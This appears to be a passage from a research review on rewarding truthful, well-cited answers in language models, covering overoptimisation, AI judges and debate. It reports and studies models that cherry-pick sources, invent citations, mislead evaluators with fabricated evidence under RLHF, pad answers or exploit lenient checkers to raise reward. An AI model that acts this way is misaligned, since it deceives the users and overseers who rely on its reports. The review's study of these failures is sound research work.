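The second model's predictions matched human preferences well up to best-of-64, but they were a good guide only when the researchers hadn't used reinforcement learning. The researchers also expected the predictions to become too optimistic for best-of-n if n grew large enough. Both reward models learned from the same pool of annotators. If those annotators overrated confident answers, both models would too, so their agreement wouldn't show that their scores were right. A second reward model can help reveal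 errors caused by too few labels, but finding errors in the labels themselves requires different evaluators or an independent check of the facts.

GopherCite's results contain a possible sign of overoptimisation. On ELI5 questions, the version trained with reinforcement learning produced fewer plausible answers as the reward model chose from more candidates. This would be expected if the reward model increasingly chose answers for their quotations at the expense of sensible replies, though the sample was small.

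### Convincing sources and representative sources

Annotators and the reward model receive only the evidence that the policy quotes, so the policy can learn to quote selectively. Suppose a search finds ten studies of a vitamin pill. Nine found no benefit and one found a large benefit. If the policy quotes only the positive study, its answer can be clear, interesting and fully supported by the quotation. An honest summary of all ten studies would be longer and more hedged, and might well score lower.

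Nakano and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure encourages the policy to "cherry-pick references" that annotators will find convincing, even if these don't fairly represent the evidence. They expected the problem to grow with more capable models and with harder or more subjective questions. A weak policy takes whatever its first search returns, but a stronger one can run many searches and learn which pages persuade people, so its quotations become less representative of the available evidence. Menick and colleagues give the similar example of a study that looks convincing to anyone who doesn't know that several others failed to replicate it.

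Nakano and colleagues saw an early sign of this in WebGPT's tendency to accept the assumptions in a question. They couldn't tell from their small experiment on question stance whether the labels had caused it. Neither project directly measured whether optimisation made the quotations less representative.

A policy could in principle create evidence as well as select it. Nakano and colleagues point out that a model able to fill in web forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference. If it did so by accident, reinforcement learning would probably reinforce the behaviour. WebGPT couldn't do this because it could only send search queries and follow links, but many newer agents can fill in forms.

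Both teams suggest debate as a remedy, where a second model looks for evidence against the answer. In the vitamin example, the second model would only have to find one of the other nine studies. Debate changes what the annotator sees, so collecting more labels of the old kind would not replace it.

### Do models learn to mislead their evaluators?

Cherry-picking is one case of a more general worry that a policy trained on human approval might get better at winning approval without getting better at the task. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tests whether this happens under ordinary training.

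In their main task, a model read a question about a long story, picked one of two answers and argued for it. The researchers trained it with reinforcement learning against either a reward model built for this task or a general one built from Chatbot Arena votes. They then gave 35 evaluators the story, the question and the model's argument, with three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In a second task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked. The training reward for this task depended only on whether the program passed two easy tests.

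| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The models' actual accuracy barely improved. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. Wen and colleagues found that the trained models defended wrong answers with selected or invented evidence and with consistent but untrue arguments. They presented this as a result of standard training in which no one tried to make the model misleading.

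Other researchers later tried to build on the work and found serious problems in the code. The stories average about 5,000 tokens, but the training code cut them off after 482, so in most cases the model couldn't have worked out the right answer. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the model's argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding good but couldn't check it against the story. In the re-run, the trained model gave the same letter as its answer about 98% of the time.

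The reanalysis then repeated the training with the general reward model, but used full stories, a newer language model and a prompt to reason step by step. Accuracy rose substantially along with the reward. When the researchers withheld the missing text again but kept the other changes, accuracy was much lower, but it still didn't fall as the reward rose. The original pattern therefore seems to have depended on several details of the setup, and it isn't clear which mattered most.

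The reanalysis didn't repeat the study with human evaluators, retrain with the task-specific reward or re-run the programming experiment. The code for that experiment had cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions. Wen and colleagues replied that truncation is common in popular training software, and that they withheld the story from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who don't have time to read long documents.

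The human results remain valid as measurements. People who had the story in front of them approved more wrong answers from the trained models, but the claim that standard training produced those models no longer holds. The experiment better supports the narrower conclusion that training favours whatever sounds convincing when neither the policy nor the reward model can find out what is true. Both sides accept that optimising for approval can create an incentive to mislead, but they disagree about how strong that incentive is in practice.

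Systems that cite sources fall somewhere between the two versions of the experiment. GopherCite's policy could often have derived the right answer from the page, but its reward model received only the quotation, which may not be enough to tell a fair quotation from a misleading one.

### Fabricated citations and the number of references

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested whether training makes language models invent references. "Reward hacking" here means scoring well on a stand-in for quality while doing worse on quality itself. Naboulsi put 900 questions on law, science and medicine to twelve open models: three base models, which had only learned to predict text, and three later training stages of each. Naboulsi registered the hypotheses and analysis before querying the models.

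Under a neutral prompt, an estimated 34% of the trained models' answers contained at least one fabricated citation. The rate rose to 74% when the prompt asked for at least two citations. It was about 45% when the prompt asked for a longer answer without mentioning sources, so length explains only part of the rise. In the base models, asking for citations lowered the rate from 9% to under 1%, mostly because they seldom cited anything. A fourth base model, added later, behaved like the trained ones.

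This fits the idea that training rewards the appearance of support, but preference labels can't explain most of the increase, because most of it came at the first stage of training, when the models learned to imitate example answers. The odds of fabrication were about 10 times those of the base models after that stage and 17 times after training on preferences, with no further rise at the last stage. Naboulsi notes that instruction-following alone could explain the effect, because a model that has learned to do as it is told will produce two citations when asked for two, whether or not they are real.

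In all three families, preference training raised the number of citations per answer by more than half over the imitation stage. Naboulsi also built a simple preference model that used only surface features, namely how many citations an answer had, whether they were in a standard format, and whether the authors and venues looked plausible. It scored a trained model's answer higher than a base model's 86% of the time. But of the 904 pairs with equal numbers of citations, 856 were ties, so the scores depended mainly on the number of citations and little on how plausible they looked.

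That model was a deliberately naive stand-in, and real reward models may behave differently. Hou and colleagues tested Skywork-Critic-70B, which its developers had trained to compare answers. On SciArena, the model was 12.8 points less likely to choose an answer when that answer's lead in total citations grew by one standard deviation, a much larger drop than the experts showed. It favoured answers with more varied sources, and length had little effect on its choices.

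It was less good at detecting wrong citations. On ResearchQA, it did not clearly penalise mismatched references, although the human experts disliked them. Hou and colleagues also deliberately damaged reference lists and tested Skywork-Critic and three general language models on the results. Wrong dates or scrambled titles made all four between 6 and 20 points less likely to choose an answer. Swapping the web addresses, so that each title pointed to the wrong page, reduced that likelihood by only 2 to 4 points. None of the four could open the pages. Training a policy against such a model would reward a tidy reference list much more than links to the right evidence.

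Developers can test for some of these weaknesses before training. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses a benchmark that covers seven superficial influences on reward models, including length, assertiveness and appeals to authority. A reward model could pass it and still be unable to recognise an unsupported claim. An automatic citation checker could help, although *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) warns that a policy can learn to exploit a lenient checker.

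None of these studies changed the reward and measured the effect on citations. Naboulsi points out that this experiment is needed to show that the reward causes fabrication. Developers could train two copies of the same policy, one with a reward model given only the answer and its references, and one with a reward that also depends on whether the cited pages exist and back the claims. If the first copy invented more references, the difference in reward would be the likely cause.

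## Can AI models judge truthfulness and source support, or help annotators do so?

Language models can check whether a passage supports a sentence much faster than annotators can, and in some recent tests they made few mistakes. Their ability to judge truth is less well established, partly because researchers often use other language models to decide which test answers are true. Checking an answer against its own citations also can't reveal evidence that the policy left out.

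### Four ways to use an AI judge

| Use | What the AI judge does | Training signal | Is a pairwise reward model still needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing answers | Picks the better of two answers | The AI judge's comparison label | Usually, though developers can also reward the policy with the judge's choice directly |
| Checking claims | Checks each claim against the page cited for it | The share of claims that pass | No |
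| Applying a rubric | Checks an answer against a written list of criteria | The weighted share of criteria the answer meets | No |
| Assisting an annotator | Suggests labels or points out unsupported claims | The annotator's own comparison | Yes, as in WebGPT |

In the Great Wall example, a claim checker would pass the false answer because the answer's source supports it. An AI judge comparing the two answers would probably pick the true one, since the myth is famous, but its label would reflect the judge's training data. A rubric item such as "explains that the wall isn't visible from the Moon" would also catch the error, but whoever writes the rubric has to find that out first.

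### How well did GPT-4o judge support at TREC?

*Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared human assessors' judgments of source support with those of OpenAI's GPT-4o, using answers from 45 systems to 36 queries. The queries, such as one about how Taylor Swift's age affects her relationships, came from Bing's search logs and called for long answers.

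The assessors and GPT-4o labelled each sentence of an answer on a three-level scale:

- **Full support:** the cited passage backs all of the information in the sentence.
- **Partial support:** the passage backs some of it.
- **No support:** the passage backs none of it.

Systems could cite up to 20 passages for a sentence, but to save money the researchers had only the first passage judged. GPT-4o received one sentence and one passage at a time and returned a label without an explanation.

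For 22 of the queries, assessors labelled 6,742 sentences from scratch. For the other 14, they labelled 4,165 sentences after seeing GPT-4o's label for each, which they could correct.

| Human label compared with GPT-4o's | From scratch | Correcting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 56.0% | 72.1% |
| One level apart | 36.6% | 20.4% |
| Full support against no support | 7.4% | 7.6% |

Given how often each label came up, chance alone would produce about 34% agreement, so the 56% agreement corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.33. GPT-4o was also more lenient. It found no support for 18% of sentences, compared with 35% for assessors working from scratch.

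GPT-4o and the human annotators agreed much better about whole systems than about individual answers. When Thakur and colleagues ranked the systems by how well their citations supported their answers, the human and GPT-4o rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.88, so they put about 94% of pairs of systems in the same order. For individual answers the correlation was 0.47, or about 74% of pairs in the same order, ignoring ties. Many errors cancel out over a system's 22 answers. GPT-4o is therefore a reasonable tool for comparing systems, but a policy learns from the scores of individual answers, where the errors remain.

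GPT-4o may be right when it disagrees with an assessor. The researchers sampled 537 disagreements and had an independent person label the sentences again from scratch. For sentences that assessors had also labelled from scratch, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the assessor 31% of the time. If this person was always right, and GPT-4o and the assessors were right whenever they agreed with each other, GPT-4o would have been right about 78% of the time and the assessors about 70%.

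That is generous to both, and it depends heavily on one person's judgments. Half of the independent judge's labels were "full support", while the assessors had given "no support" to 47% of the same sentences. Some of the judge's extra agreement with GPT-4o may come from both being lenient. Another language model, Llama 3.1 405B, also agreed more with GPT-4o, but two language models may well make the same mistakes.

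*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025), a longer account of the study, gives examples of errors by both the human assessors and GPT-4o. One answer stated that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated. The cited passage gives both ages, but the assessor chose "no support". In another case, an assessor labeled a sentence about Harry Styles as fully supported although the passage didn't mention him, perhaps because the assessor already knew the story. GPT-4o sometimes overlooked the end of a sentence, treated police and security specialists as the same, or labeled a sentence as partially supported when the passage only shared its theme.

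### Does seeing the AI's label improve human judgement?

The rise from 56% to 72.1% has two possible explanations. GPT-4o's label may have prompted assessors to look again and find something they had missed, such as a statement at the end of a long passage. Or they may have accepted the label whenever they were unsure.

The pattern of disagreement fits both explanations. Outright contradictions were as common as before, and only disagreements of one level became rarer. People would overrule an obvious error whether they were using the AI's labels as guidance or deferring to them. They most need guidance on the line between partial and full support, but they also defer most easily there. The two conditions also used different queries, so some of the rise in agreement may have nothing to do with the AI's labels.

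The review of disagreements doesn't settle the question, because it covered only labels that assessors had rejected. If assessors were deferring to GPT-4o, the harm would be in the wrong labels they accepted. The review does suggest that many of the assessors' corrections were mistakes. Even when assessors had seen GPT-4o's label and rejected it, the independent judge agreed with GPT-4o 52% of the time and with the assessors 37% of the time.

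A proper test would randomly choose which annotators see an AI label for each sentence, and would make some of the labels wrong on purpose. If annotators who saw a wrong label made the same mistake more often than those who saw no label, the label caused some of those mistakes. One reason to take this risk seriously is that the experts mentioned earlier deferred to an AI model more readily outside their own specialty.

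Annotators who defer to an AI assistant do more harm to a reward model than careless annotators, because they repeat the assistant's mistakes in common, and collecting more labels can't correct errors that annotators share. Developers could reduce the risk of deference by having the assistant point to the relevant words in the source instead of giving a verdict, or by showing its verdict only after the annotator has chosen.

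### How accurate are newer judges?

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, tested reward models and AI judges on six skills, two of which bear on truthfulness.

The factuality part has 475 questions, each with one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones, so guessing scores 25%. Some of the inaccurate answers came from models instructed to make subtle errors.

The ties part has 102 questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between correct and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the correct ones. Suppose "red" scores 2.0, "green" 1.8 and "brown" 0.5. The gap of 1.3 is larger than the spread of 0.2, so the model does well. If "red" scored 4.0 and "green" 1.0, the order would still be right, but the model would reward a policy much more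 for choosing "red" over "green" than for choosing a correct answer over a wrong one.

| Judge | Date of score | Factuality | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMUnit (based on Qwen2.5-72B) | 2025 | 87.2 | 90.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (based on Llama 3.1 8B) | 2025 | 84.6 | 81.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2025 | 82.7 | 83.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 75.5 | 81.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | June 2026 | 69.1 | not reported |
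| DeepSeek-V4-Flash with reusable guidance | June 2026 | 84.4 | not reported |
| Qwen3-8B | June 2026 | 52.2 | not reported |
| Qwen3-8B with reusable guidance | June 2026 | 64.3 | not reported |

The 2026 scores come from *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which set aside some of the questions to develop its guidance, so they aren't strictly comparable with the 2025 scores. Some other ties scores, including those in *VERA* (2026), come from judges that pick a single answer, so they can't be compared with the margin-based scores in the table.

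Small reward models do much worse. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) reports factuality scores of 37.5 and 27.6 for ordinary reward models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. The second score is barely better than guessing.

Yue and colleagues also found that a rubric can make a judge worse. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote its own rubric for each question before judging, its factuality score fell from 69.1 to 65.0. A model writing a rubric from the question alone can't anticipate where the answers will differ. In a sample of Qwen3-8B's failures, the most common fault was a missing criterion (34%), followed by rigid or irrelevant criteria (24%).

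The researchers got better results by studying 100 labeled examples, then writing guidance once for each skill on how the judge should compare answers and what it should prioritize. Part of the gain may come from learning this benchmark's labeling conventions.

Those labels are the main weakness of the factuality scores. Malik and colleagues had two language models judge each answer's accuracy and kept the answer only if both agreed, with spot checks by the researchers. A judge tested on these labels would not lose points for sharing the two models' misconceptions, and the test leaves out answers on which the models disagreed, which may be the hardest. The answers also don't need citations, so the scores show little about how well a judge checks sources.

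Two tests from 2026 come closer to that:

- Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, had DeepSeek-V3.2 decide whether cited pages supported 164 statements. It matched their own manual judgement 95.1% of the time. The statements came from only ten research sessions.
- Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, audited VeriScore, an automatic checker that compares claims with web search results instead of cited pages. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims. VeriScore matched the labels they settled on 84% of the time, while they matched each other 78% of the time.

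On claims where the two researchers agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A policy trained on its verdicts would rarely earn reward for a false claim but would often lose reward for a true one, and it might learn to avoid facts that are hard to find by searching.

### Rewarding verified citations directly

Zhang, Lv and colleagues used their citation checker to train a research agent, a language model that searches the web over many steps. Each training question requires a chain of facts and has a known short answer. An invented example is "A novelist was born in the same town as a certain physicist. Who directed the film of the novelist's first book?"

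1. Before training, a language model splits the question into separate statements, with placeholders for the people and things the agent has to find. Here there are five: the physicist was born in the town, the novelist was born in the town, the novelist wrote the book, the film is based on the book, and the director made the film.
2. The agent does its research and writes a response with citations. The judge checks which of the placeholders the response names.
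3. For each statement whose names are all filled in, the judge decides whether the cited pages fully support it. Only the first 20 links count, so that the agent can't gain by citing everything.
4. A program discards supported statements that don't connect to the final answer through other supported statements.
5. The citation score is the share of all the statements that remain.

Suppose the cited pages support every statement except that the film is based on the book. Four of the five statements are supported, but only the one about the director is still connected to the answer, so the score is 1/5 rather than 4/5. Without this rule, an agent could earn points for well-cited facts unrelated to its conclusion.

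The reward for each response is then

(1 − α) · c + α · c · s

where c is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not, s is the citation score divided by the best one among the agent's attempts at that question, and α is 0.3. A correct answer with the best citations earns 1. If another attempt scored 5/5, the response with the broken chain earns 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76. A wrong answer earns nothing, however good its citations look.

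The table shows results for a 30-billion-parameter agent on BrowseComp, a set of hard web research questions. The last two columns give the number of statements per question, out of an average of 10.1, on a subset of questions that every version solved.

| Training | Accuracy | Statements supported | Supported and connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 20.5% | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| + reward for correct answers | 18.9% | 5.3 | 4.0 |
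| + reward for correct answers and citations | 24.8% | 6.6 | 5.2 |

Rewarding correct answers alone made the agent support fewer of the statements. It had learned to guess from the last few clues in a question without verifying the others. Adding the citation score reversed this and raised accuracy by an average of 6.0 points across four benchmarks, compared with rewarding correct answers alone. The counts of supported statements somewhat favour the new method because its training used the same kind of check.

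Checking the agent's final answer against a known one is an important safeguard. When the researchers gave a smaller agent credit for citations even if its final answer was wrong, its accuracy on BrowseComp fell from 17.5% to 13.3%, below the 14.7% it reached with no citation score. Most questions people ask, such as "Why is the sea salty?", have no short answer to match, so this safeguard isn't available for them.

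*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on open questions of that kind. Before training, a language model searched the web and wrote a rubric for each question. During training, it compared the policy's latest answers and added criteria, including ones against tricks it found, such as copying passages word for word to make the citations look accurate. The researchers dropped criteria on which all answers scored the same. The trained model's average score on four benchmarks rose from 53.9 to 65.6.

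They also added a separate reward for good citations, but continuing the same training run with and without it gave comparable results, so the rubrics seem to have produced the gains. The policy had already learned from example answers how to cite, so a citation reward might still help a policy that cites badly.

### What automatic checks miss

Rewarding a model for supported claims may not make it more truthful. Amatya and colleagues retrained the same 8-billion-parameter model with five published methods for improving factual accuracy, three of which reward claims that pass an automatic check. None clearly improved on the original model, which had an accuracy of 41.6% on TruthfulQA. Three of the methods left accuracy within two points of that, and the other two lowered it to 23.1% and 17.0%. On long answers, the only significant improvement that wasn't a side effect of one-word replies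 was 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1.

This is weaker evidence against the methods than it seems, because the researchers trained a model with each method only once, often for much less time than the method's developers had, and adjusted only a small part of the model's weights. It still shows that the published gains are fragile.

Such a reward can favor padding. In FactGRPO, one of the methods, the main term is S / (1 + T), where T is the number of claims in an answer and S is the number that evidence supports. An answer with ten claims, eight of them supported, scores 8/11 = 0.73. Adding ten true but irrelevant claims raises this to 18/21 = 0.86. Amatya and colleagues found supported but irrelevant claims in 36% of the trained model's biographies, but the other methods that gave long answers had them at least as often, so it isn't clear that this reward made padding more common.

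The verdict also depends on which source the checker uses. When the researchers checked biography claims against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 points and the ranking of the methods changed. Neither source is complete, and a true claim that the checker can't find gets the same label as a false one.

Poor sources and missing evidence are harder to deal with. A checker that only compares a claim with its cited page will pass an answer that relies on the carrot growers or quotes only the one favourable study out of ten.

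A rubric can cover both problems if its author has researched the subject, as the assessors in TREC's DRAGUN task did for news articles. Their questions were worth four points for essential information, two for useful information and one for background. An AI judge then marked whether each system's report supported, partly supported or contradicted the assessors' answers. Zhang, Smucker and Clarke report a Kendall correlation of 0.87 between the AI judge's ranking of the reports and the human ranking, though people still had to do the research.

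### Debate

WebGPT and GopherCite suggest debate as a remedy for selective quotation. Debate is meant to bring out missing evidence without anyone researching it in advance. One model argues for a claim and another argues against it, each quoting sources, and a judge decides which is right. That decision can serve as a training label. The method relies on weak arguments being easier to expose than to defend, which may not be true for every subject.

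*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles. Half of the 68 participants held mainstream views on COVID-19 and half held sceptical ones. Each participant judged a claim true or false, read three rounds of argument in which they could ask questions, and then judged the claim again. In some sessions two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides, and in the others one copy argued for a randomly chosen side.

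| Judges | Accuracy after debate | Accuracy after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| All | 70.1% (from 63.2%) | 60.0% (from 61.4%) |
| Mainstream views | 71.1% (from 64.2%) | 55.9% (from 63.4%) |
| Sceptical views | 69.0% (from 62.0%) | 64.3% (from 59.3%) |

Debate's advantage over a single adviser was significant overall and among people with mainstream views, but not among the sceptics. Most of the difference in the mainstream group came from people who started with the correct answer. A single adviser talked them out of it in 23% of sessions, compared with 9% for debate.

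The comparison disadvantages the single adviser, which had to argue for the wrong side about half of the time. The published figures imply that judges were right in about 84% of sessions when the adviser was right and 37% when it was wrong. If judges responded to a more reliable adviser in the same way, one that was right more than about 70% of the time would have helped them more than debate did. Debate is therefore most useful when nobody knows how reliable the adviser is, as is often the case while a policy is being trained.

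Other experiments have had mixed results:

- In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges answered questions about stories that only the debaters could read. When the debaters were people, judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% for a single human adviser. When the debaters were AI models, the figures were 78% for debate and 80% for a single adviser, with no significant difference. The AI debaters quoted less than half as much of the story as people did and often repeated themselves.
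- *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used ten scientific and technological discoveries that take expertise to judge. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. On related topics it rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which was not significant. As the title indicates, AI judges weaker than the debaters didn't benefit.

The result for weaker AI judges matters because developers would probably want AI judges for most debates, since human judges are slow. In the COVID-19 experiment, a session took about 11 minutes and settled only one claim. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more hopeful and treats debate as a way for a weak judge to produce reward labels. It also notes that accurate verdicts alone are not enough to support an argument for training honest systems this way. For example, one must also assume that debaters can't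 win by making an argument too tangled for the judge to follow.

Rahman and colleagues gave their debaters relevant sources in advance. Their experiment therefore shows that people judge better after hearing both sides of the available evidence, but it doesn't test whether a debater would find a study that the other side left out.
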